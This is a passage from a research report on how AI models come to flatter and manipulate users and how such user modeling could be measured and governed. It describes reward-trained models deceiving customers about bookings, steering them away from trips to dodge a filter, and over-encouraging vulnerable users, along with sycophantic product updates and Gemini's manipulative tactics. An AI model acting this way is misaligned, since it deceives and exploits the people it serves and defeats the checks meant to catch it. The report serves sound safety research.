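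Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made the tests more misleading, because the scores improved while the harm in therapy conversations fell only a little, even when these examples made up most of the data. Going by the scores, a company could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it failed in the therapy setting. The filter caught most of the harmful replies there, but among the replies it let through, users gave higher ratings to those that were slightly more encouraging. The model learned that encouragement led to higher ratings and became much more encouraging than any example it had trained on. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost every conversation, but the model's behavior was still harmful.

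In the booking setting, the filter detected lies about successful bookings, so the model learned instead to talk customers out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter didn't detect this as manipulation. Customers may not notice it either, because if they decide to stay home, they won't discover at the airport that the tool failed to book their trip.

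A stronger filter than GPT-4o-mini would probably catch more of the subtle steering. It would help less with the failure in the therapy setting, where the filter already caught most harmful replies and the model learned from differences between acceptable replies.

### What happened in real products

A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem with a live product when it released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the combination of this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some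 cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI didn't catch the problem before releasing the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the positive results. It started to withdraw the update three days after the release.

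This supports Williams and colleagues' warning that approval can reward bad behavior and that general tests can miss it. But OpenAI describes a model that was too agreeable overall, which is probably why the company noticed so quickly. If only 2% of users had received harmful replies, fewer people would have complained, and most testers would have seen nothing wrong.

Meta has tested a reward based on approval more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, then rewarded the chatbot for such replies. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

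| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye too often, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. In the most extreme cases, it said "bye" in reply after reply. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight on hearts and by 16% with the higher one.

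The experiment shows that a small extra reward for approval can change how a real chatbot behaves in ways its developers didn't ask for, although learning to say "bye" is a crude trick that hardly counts as manipulation. The model that predicted hearts took up to ten turns of conversation as input, so it might have learned that different users reward different things. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently.

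### Does approval always favor flattery?

Later work disputes the simple claim that people teach models to flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, examined three collections of human choices between AI replies. In one, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Many of the choices that favored agreement were reasonable, because the user was right.

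The results also depended on who made the choices. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. These findings make it less likely that human feedback always leads to flattery, but they don't refute the argument by Williams and colleagues, which requires only that a small minority of users reward harmful replies.

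Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a model can learn to agree too much without any human feedback. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, with 20 such sets of rules and with 20 opposite ones. Models trained with the first 20 sets agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite sets. The result shows how a developer who wants a supportive assistant could get a sycophantic one, but not how common the problem is, because the researchers picked qualities that were likely to cause it.

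### Memory and agreement

An assistant can also become more sycophantic after training, when it receives information about its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks instead of what they normally used, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

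Each model answered with no context, with a student's past chats, and with a memory profile summarizing those chats. The last two columns show the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | With past chats | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
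| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Memory profiles had the largest effects, but they came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may have caused part of the increase. Unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student also made three of the models 5 to 15 points more sycophantic. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

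Jain and colleagues found no sign that a model agreed more with people whose personality it understood better. The students also rated how closely the model's explanations of political topics, such as immigration, matched their own views. Past chats made the match closer only when the model had inferred those views accurately. So a model can flatter users without knowing much about them, but it has to infer their opinions accurately to mirror them.

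The study's use of real conversations makes it more realistic than most, but it was still a laboratory test. The researchers built the memory profiles themselves because they could not study the memory features of commercial products directly. The sample was also small, and the participants were all students.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports a much more dramatic result from PRISK, a set of tests for the side effects of personalization. To measure sycophancy, a language model compared each reply with a general one and rated, from 1 to 5, how well it resisted drifting toward the user's preferences. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Across 13 models, the average score fell from 86.9 without personal information to 25.3 with both a profile and retrieved memories, equivalent to a drop from about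 4.5 to 2.0 on the original scale. The paper gives the decline as 61.7%, but that figure is the difference in points, and the relative decline is 71%. Neither figure measures how much more often the models flattered people.

The profile caused most of the drop in the average, which was 30.9 with a profile alone and 67.3 with memories alone. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the replies switched sides too, which is strong evidence that the models were following that preference.

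However, following a user's preference is not always wrong. Someone who asks which of two cities to visit wants an answer that suits them rather than a general one. PRISK's questions should have had neutral answers, but its score measures movement toward the user, which is broader than agreement with a false claim. The score also reflects more than personalization, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 49.0 without personal information. The human checkers agreed with the judge's sycophancy ratings about 85% of the time.

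Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting agreement only where a reply should have corrected or challenged the user. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for an invented person. Adding that person's profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while adding someone else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This test is a better guide than PRISK to how often personalization makes a model endorse something it shouldn't, although the users were invented and the messages were designed to invite agreement.

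The variation between models suggests that developers can reduce the problem. In PRISK, a simple fix was to have the model first check whether it needed the personal information. This largely stopped irrelevant remarks about people's lives, such as a comparison with police work in an economics explanation for a retired officer. It helped less with sycophancy, where GPT-5.4-mini's score improved from 20.3 to 48.0 but stayed far below the 99.5 it achieved without personal information.

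Besides sycophancy, another risk is that harmless personal memories can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, as Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*.

### Engagement and advertising

A sycophantic reply may harm the user without benefiting anyone else. It becomes profitable if it brings people back or persuades them to buy something. Companies consider whether people come back. Han and colleagues chose heart emojis partly because they were linked to people continuing to use the product. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. OpenAI says it examines usage patterns, among other things, when it tests an update on a small group of users.

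Slingshot AI has gone further, training its mental-health chatbot, Ash, partly to bring users back (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, 2026). The researchers built a model that predicts 39 things a user might do next, such as agree, complain, gain an insight or return within a few days. They could then combine these predictions into a reward and test that reward on simulated users.

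Rewarding only replies that users would agree with achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention from combining all the signals. A company that cared only about retention would therefore have little reason to reward anything else. Under other rewards aimed at pleasing users, simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues concluded that these users were revealing less, though the change could look like better mental health.

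Slingshot argues that retention is a reasonable goal because a chatbot can't help people who have left. Ash users who engaged more also improved more on a depression questionnaire, but this may be because people who are already getting better tend to stay. In a live test, the version trained on the full combination increased both retention and signs of therapeutic progress. This suggests that a company can pursue engagement without sacrificing the signs of welfare it measures, though such signs can mislead, as the shorter messages did.

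Advertisers pay for attention, clicks or purchases, and a user model can help produce them, as it seemed to do for the Facebook ads matched to personality. The effect on an assistant depends on whether revenue influences how the model is trained or selected. If a company uses a conversation to choose an ad and places it beside the answer, the model that writes the answer gets no reward for the sale. But if the company trains the model on sales, or keeps whichever version earns more in live tests, the assistant is optimized partly for revenue and could come to mislead customers without anyone telling it to.

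El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this kind of competition by training language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were told to remain truthful. The experiment supports Williams and colleagues' general point, but the models wrote messages for a whole audience, so it doesn't show that they would learn to target individuals.

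### What the companies do about it

After the failure in April 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user ratings were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to the impressions of expert testers. These measures address the mistakes that led to the release.

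Meta's main safeguard in the heart experiment was to balance approval against helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues favored the version with the lower weight on hearts, which lost much less helpfulness and showed no obvious tricks. They also warned against using predicted hearts alone to decide whether to release a model. Slingshot rewards signs of therapeutic progress as well as retention, and tests each reward on simulated users before exposing real users to the result. When the simulations and live experiments both showed a significant change, they agreed on its direction 86% of the time. The company also rejected the reward with the highest predicted retention because it made users write even less.

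Most of these safeguards compare averages across users, so they work best against problems that affect many people. In the invented example, exploiting 2% of users raised the average rating. A reader of Williams and colleagues' blog post suggested rerunning the safety tests with susceptible users' information included. The researchers replied that a company could afford to do this regularly with every user's stored memory, and that it would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behavior.

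## How could user-modeling depth be measured?

The most complete published test of AI manipulation is in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut et al., March 2026). The test measured how far Gemini 3 Pro could change people's beliefs and behavior and how often it used manipulative tactics, but not how well it understood the people it talked to. A test of user-modeling depth could reuse much of the method but would have to add a measure of how well the model understands each person.

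### Google DeepMind's manipulation test

The test consisted of nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some rated a policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

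About a third of the participants were a control group, who turned over six cards that favored one side and never talked to an AI model. Everyone else talked to Gemini for at least five rounds while it secretly argued for one side. For half of them, Gemini had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had the goal but no prescribed tactics, and it had instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

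Participants then gave their opinion again and made two choices. The first was whether to do something free, such as sign a petition or ask to see a financial adviser. The second was whether to spend money, by donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, staking extra money on their investment choice, or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

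A second language model searched Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception or memory
- maligning an out-group

Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. The table shows how many people switched sides, among those who started on the opposite side from the cards or Gemini.

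| Subject | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy studies, the instructions more than tripled the share of replies with cues, but the rise from 46% to 49% was not statistically significant. People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used guilt mostly with people who were already resisting. Still, a company can't estimate a model's influence by counting its cues.

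The counts are also uncertain. The model that searched for cues was right on 94.8% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57.3% of difficult ones.

Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where 62% of the people it tried to manipulate staked the extra money, compared with 52% of the control group. It made no significant difference to donations or supplement trials. The health results may have been weak partly because the cards, written as reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country can't replace tests in others.

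This design shows that a conversation with Gemini can influence people more than a set of cards. But Gemini received no information about individuals in any version, so the test can't show whether such information would have made it more effective. Moore and colleagues point out that a persuasion experiment that doesn't control what the persuader knows can't distinguish a good understanding of the listener from rhetoric that works well on people in general. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of highly personalized manipulation of vulnerable people to future work.

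### What a test of user modeling could add

A fuller test could combine four measures. The combination is a proposal, although researchers have already tried most of its parts separately.

1. **Accuracy:** how correctly the model infers a person's traits and current state from a fixed set of data.
2. **Prediction:** how well it foresees that person's reaction to a message.
3. **Personalization effect:** how much a profile of the person changes the outcome.
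4. **Effect on susceptible users:** how large that change is for the people who are easiest to influence.

The first two measure user-modeling depth itself and correspond to P(θ | d) and P(r | m, θ) in the earlier formula. The other two measure what a system can do with that depth.

### Accuracy at inferring traits and states

Volunteers could donate some of their messages and answer questions about themselves, including how they felt when they wrote them. Each model would then predict those answers from the same messages, given first ten, then a hundred, then all of them. Reporting accuracy at each step would prevent a product with large archives from seeming better at inference than it is.

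The percentage of correct answers is a poor score for rare conditions. If one volunteer in ten is depressed, a model that calls nobody depressed is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. A better score compares the probability that the model gives to the true answer with the share of people for whom that answer is true:

score = average of log₂ [P(θ | d) / P(θ)]

If 10% of people are depressed, a model that assigns everyone a 10% probability of depression scores zero. A model that assigns 60% to someone who is depressed scores log₂(0.6/0.1), or about 2.6 bits. If it assigns 60% to someone who isn't, it loses about 1.2 bits, because it gave the true answer a probability of 40% when the base rate was 90%.

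Open-ended facts, such as a fear of failure at work, have no fixed list of answers, so testers need a different method. They could adapt one that Li and colleagues use to check how well an outsider can reconstruct an assistant's hidden user model. It matches each claim to a list of reference claims, then calculates precision, the share of the claims that are right, and recall, the share of the reference list that the claims cover. If a volunteer confirms ten facts and a model makes eight claims, six of which match, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Both measures are necessary because a model can get high precision by making very few claims, or high recall by making hundreds.

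A model may score low only because it has learned to refuse. Many assistants avoid guessing at someone's mental health, but an operator might remove that reluctance with different instructions or further training, so testers would have to try to remove it too. A high score can also mislead. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) notes that a model may read a person's state correctly but apply that understanding badly.

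Accuracy figures should come from real people, because the wording of synthetic conversations can give the answers away. In one case, a simple word-counting classifier scored over 90% on such conversations. Simulated users are good enough for checking that the test software works, and they make scoring easy because the tester writes each profile and so knows every right answer.

### Predicting a reaction

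When models predicted how much real people's beliefs would change, they had already read the whole conversation. A stricter test would require the prediction before the person sees any message. Testers could prepare two messages, have the model predict which would work better on each participant, and then send one at random regardless of the prediction.

For about half of the participants, the random message would match the one the model chose. Their results show what would have happened if everyone had received the model's choice. In the invented sales example, a model that identified anxious users with 80% accuracy would show a 16% sales rate in this group. The best single message sold to 14% of users, so the model's knowledge of individuals would add two percentage points. This procedure tests whether the model can tell which message suits each person, which is what a manipulator needs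 to know. A model that can only tell which people are easily persuaded by anything would do no better than the best single message.

However, the score would depend on the messages and the kind of influence. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o's predictions correlated most strongly with real belief change (0.54) when the assistant was personalized and had a harmful hidden goal. When the assistant was personalized but had a benign goal, the correlations for all four models were only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt strategies have more predictable effects.

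Testers would also need to know the best achievable score, because people are inconsistent. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate this. Its 530 participants, from 52 countries, each talked to four models, rated them and separately ranked them. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time, so nobody could expect to predict the rankings perfectly.

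The same study shows why simulated users are unsuitable for this measure. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and description of their own values. The simulated rankings closely matched the human ones when averaged over all participants. But GPT-4o picked the individual's favorite model only 40% of the time when it read the person's actual conversations and 32% when it held conversations of its own, compared with 25% for random guessing.

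Simulations of belief change have similar problems. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Using simulated people to measure user modeling would also be circular, because a model would score well by predicting another model.

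### The effect on outcomes

Testers could measure the personalization effect by adding a second random assignment to Google DeepMind's design. All participants would talk to the same system, but it would have an accurate profile of some, a stranger's profile for others, and no profile for the rest. Its instructions would otherwise have to be identical. The outcomes measured could stay the same, including the choices that involve money.

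A poor comparison can greatly exaggerate the effect of personalization, as *PRISM-X* illustrates for people's ratings of models. Participants rated a model trained on their own past preferences 5.8 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than an ordinary one. But they also rated a model trained on everybody's preferences together 4.3 points higher than the ordinary one, so only about 1.5 points came from fitting the individual. In a third version, which put a description of the user in the prompt, ratings fell by 3.6 points, largely because the replies were shorter. Testers should therefore check that adding a profile doesn't also change the length of the replies or the number of arguments in them.

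Even a fair comparison would measure only what a profile adds to the conversation. Testers could measure what the model infers from the conversation itself by adding a version in which another program removes personal details from the user's messages before the persuader reads them. This would be imperfect, since the details may be part of the user's argument.

The main practical difficulty is the number of people. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

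n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect the study should detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between people. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ if it exists. The table assumes σ is 25 points on a 100-point scale.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
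|---|---|
| 0.43 points (the effect in the British political experiments) | about 53,000 |
| 1 point | about 9,800 |
| 5 points | about 390 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The number also depends on the assumed standard deviation. Shen and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 22 points for changes in belief, which would reduce the number needed from 53,000 to about 41,000. If Google DeepMind had split all 10,101 of its participants equally between a group with profiles and a group without, it could have reliably detected an effect of about 1.4 points.

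Many studies are far smaller. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group in their five-day experiment on personalized assistants. With groups of that size and the same 25-point standard deviation, an estimated effect of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from about −3.6 to 3.6 points, so the true effect could be eight times the British one. A company that reports "no significant effect" should therefore also report the largest effect consistent with its data.

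Participants in that experiment earned $20 an hour. At that rate, detecting a 0.43-point effect through 20-minute conversations with 106,000 people would cost about $700,000, and detecting a 1-point effect would cost about $130,000. A large AI company could afford either, but might not want to repeat the more expensive test for every new model. It would be cheaper to have each person talk to both versions, in random order, about different subjects. If the correlation between a person's two results is 0.5, about 26,500 people would be enough to detect the 0.43-point effect. But participants might notice the difference between the versions, or become more suspicious after the first conversation.

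Simulated users would cost almost nothing, but they are a poor guide to how much people trust an AI model. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) had models imitate people deciding whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. The most accurate imitation was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. It also misjudged the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6. The human data came from only 50 people, and the models were open ones with at most 72 billion parameters, so leading models may do better. But even an error of several points would be too large for measuring an effect that may be less than one point.

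Simulated targets can also make comparisons between persuaders unreliable. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that changing the type of simulated target can change which leading models appear most persuasive. Google DeepMind also ran its policy test with simulated participants. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only the goal. Both rates are more than double those with real people, although the instructed model had the higher rate in both cases.

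### The most susceptible users

People differ in how easily AI persuades them. For example, those who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it, according to earlier research cited in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). These differences affect how many people a test needs.

Suppose that personalization moves one person in twenty by 10 points and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.5 points, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people per group. If testers could identify the susceptible people in advance, they would need only about 100 per group, though finding those 200 people would mean screening about 4,000. Even if half of the people selected weren't susceptible, the average effect among them would be 5 points, and about 390 per group would be enough. Testing the people most at risk could therefore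 take far fewer participants than testing everyone.

Testers would have to name the groups before seeing the results, because someone who checks 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if personalization has no effect. Testers also can't just look for the people who moved furthest, since some people move a long way for reasons unrelated to the profile. And because vulnerability can be brief, they would have to screen people shortly before the conversation.

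Simulated users are least reliable here. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users represented some groups worse than others, and matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. A model playing a lonely or frightened person shouldn't be expected to respond to the same things as a real one.

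One good use of simulated users is to show how an assistant responds to signs of vulnerability without exposing anybody to harmful replies, as in the experiments on training for approval. Such a test measures the assistant's propensities but can't show how many real people would have followed its advice.

### Testing on vulnerable people

If a direct test of exploitation worked, it would harm the people the research is meant to protect. Google DeepMind's researchers consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and Shen and colleagues avoided extreme subjects such as self-harm. Both teams explained the deception to participants afterwards. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their mild scenarios may understate how strongly people respond when more is at stake. Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test more serious situations, such as conversations about deeply held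 personal beliefs (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

In a two-day pilot for the relationship-advice experiment, which involved 119 people, the assistant sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this. The change was right for the participants, but it meant that the main study tested a safer assistant than some that people might use.

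Leaving vulnerable people out also has a drawback, because companies would then set safeguards using results from people who are calmer and less isolated than those most at risk. A reasonable compromise would be to test influence in a direction that benefits the participant. Researchers could check whether knowing that someone is anxious helps an assistant persuade them, using only honest arguments, to go to bed on time or keep a medical appointment. As with the clinic and the seller, the ability to predict a reaction is the same whichever goal it serves. The result would probably understate the danger, because the assistant couldn't use lies or exaggerated fears, but a large effect would be a clear warning.

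Testers could also start with small groups, have independent clinicians who can stop a conversation, and ask participants to consent to some deception before the study begins. They could recruit people who are already tired or worried instead of making them so. The data would need protection too, because a record of which messages worked on which vulnerable people would be useful for training a manipulative system. Researchers might publish the overall results but keep the conversations private.

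### Auditing real conversations

Google DeepMind cautions that behavior in its laboratory studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behavior. Cha argues that tests with simulated users and no memory can miss the harms that matter most in personalized systems, because those harms develop through a person's history with the assistant. Such tests also tend to assume that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way, and that a person's view of what is harmful never changes. For example, someone might at first enjoy food suggestions based on their culture but later find them reductive.

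Cha proposes letting users mark a reply as harmful when it appears and, if they wish, explain why. Users could also see how others with similar experiences had described a problem, and adopt, change or reject that description. The reports would shape the user's own later conversations and inform developers.

This would burden some users more than others. People whose needs match an assistant's defaults would have little to report, while others would have to correct it repeatedly and might have to reveal private facts to explain what was wrong. Cha therefore wants participation to be voluntary and does not want safety to depend on it.

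Manipulation poses a further problem because Cha addresses harms that people notice. Someone who realizes that an assistant is playing on their guilt can report it, but a customer who is talked out of a trip after a hidden booking failure doesn't know there is anything to report. User reports would therefore catch clumsy manipulation more often than skillful manipulation.

Companies could fill part of this gap with an experiment on their own products, although this is also a proposal. They could switch off memory for a random sample of consenting users, then compare their purchases, cancellations, time spent and later regret with those of users who kept it. With hundreds of thousands of people in each group, they could detect an effect as small as 0.43 points. The experiment is also easier to justify ethically, because it takes personalization away from some people and doesn't expose anyone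 to new manipulation. Users without memory would lose some of its benefits, which the study would also measure.

Such an audit could show whether a product is harming its users now, but laboratory tests would still be needed to find out what the same model would do for an operator with worse intentions. The audit would also need outside auditors, since a company has little reason to publicize a finding that memory makes people spend more than they later think wise. To find out whether anxious users fare worse than others, the auditors would have to know which users are anxious. They could ask volunteers to fill in a questionnaire instead of inferring this from everyone's conversations, but the people who volunteer may not be the ones at greatest risk.

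## What do company frameworks and laws cover today?

The safety frameworks of the main AI companies set no threshold for how much a model can infer about its users, and neither the European Union nor the United States requires anyone to measure this ability. Some companies test how far their models can change people's minds, and data-protection laws give people rights over the conclusions a company draws about them, but neither the tests nor the laws cover a model's general ability to draw such conclusions.

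### OpenAI drops persuasion and brings back manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability for about 16 months, starting in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The framework listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous action by AI models. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its definition of the highest level of persuasion, which required that a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. A model that could do this only to frightened or lonely people would not have reached that level, however well it recognized them.

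In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories. At the time, the company had promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it thought the risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The new version tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It also named five areas for further research, none of which was persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three other ways of handling the risk: the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations into misuse. These measures may reduce manipulation, but they don't commit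 OpenAI to measuring it before each release.

A related category returned on May 28, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it complies with new laws. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It defines three capability tiers for each of the others (cyber offense, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with manipulation than testing models beforehand.

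That argument is more convincing for influence operations, OpenAI's main example, than for the manipulation of individuals. Investigators can find patterns in a campaign that uses hundreds of accounts, but there is no such pattern to find when a customer buys unnecessary insurance after one frightening conversation. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Thousands of small losses in separate conversations would be hard to count as one incident.

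The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's main policy on severe risks. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after a model called Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

### Google DeepMind adds a threshold

The first two versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024 and February 2025, had no threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added one in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

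The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) defines a Critical Capability Level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through their interactions with people. A model reaches the level only if this would likely cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind describes the level as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

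This definition considers only how much a model influences people. If a model that understood each listener perfectly and a model that used the same argument on everybody were equally persuasive, they would be at the same level. A much better ability to infer people's fears would matter under the framework only if it made a model more influential.

The framework also classifies manipulation as misuse, in which a threat actor uses the model to cause harm. An assistant that learned to exploit susceptible users because they gave it high ratings would not fit this description. The framework has separate thresholds for misalignment, but they concern a model's ability to escape human control and to speed up AI research.

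For a model that reaches the manipulation level, Google DeepMind recommends "security level 2+" to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. This is level 2 on a scale from the research organization RAND, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The same level applies to weapons and cyber capabilities. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes level 2+ as an increase.

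Google DeepMind does not recommend more costly security against manipulation, arguing that the harm would develop more slowly than in other scenarios and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both arguments are plausible for propaganda, which journalists and political opponents can see and answer. They apply less well to private conversations, where each person may receive a different message and nobody else is present to object.

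Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These exist for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation, although Google DeepMind says it may add more. If a model reached the critical level, the company could still release it after making a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It could also take into account whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards were already public.

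### Results for Gemini

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the manipulation level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people in Britain. On most measures, the model changed beliefs and behavior more than a set of cards did, but not significantly more than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results did not come near the alert threshold, which is set below the manipulation level to give early warning.

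The lack of a significant difference between the models is weak evidence that they were equally persuasive. Of the 610 people, 421 talked to an AI model. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the test could have reliably detected only a difference of about 5 points or more on a 100-point scale, based on the formula in the previous section and the same standard deviation of 25 points. This estimate is rough because Google DeepMind compared odds, not points, but the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

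Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, both when it was instructed to persuade and when it was only supposed to help a simulated user make a decision. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that the cues made the model more effective, and it bases its decision about the threshold mainly on effectiveness.

Outside testers also gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone, without any trick to get around its safeguards. GPT and Claude models complied with almost no requests on the most extreme topics. The two tests counted different things, since an attempt to persuade need not contain anything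 overtly harmful. A capability threshold doesn't capture this difference between companies, because it concerns what a model can do, not which requests it will comply with.

Manipulation takes up more space in Google's later reporting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has about 11 pages on whether the model reached the manipulation level, compared with about five on the critical level for weapons and two on cyber capabilities. However, its safeguard evaluations have sections only for weapons and cyber misuse.

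### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

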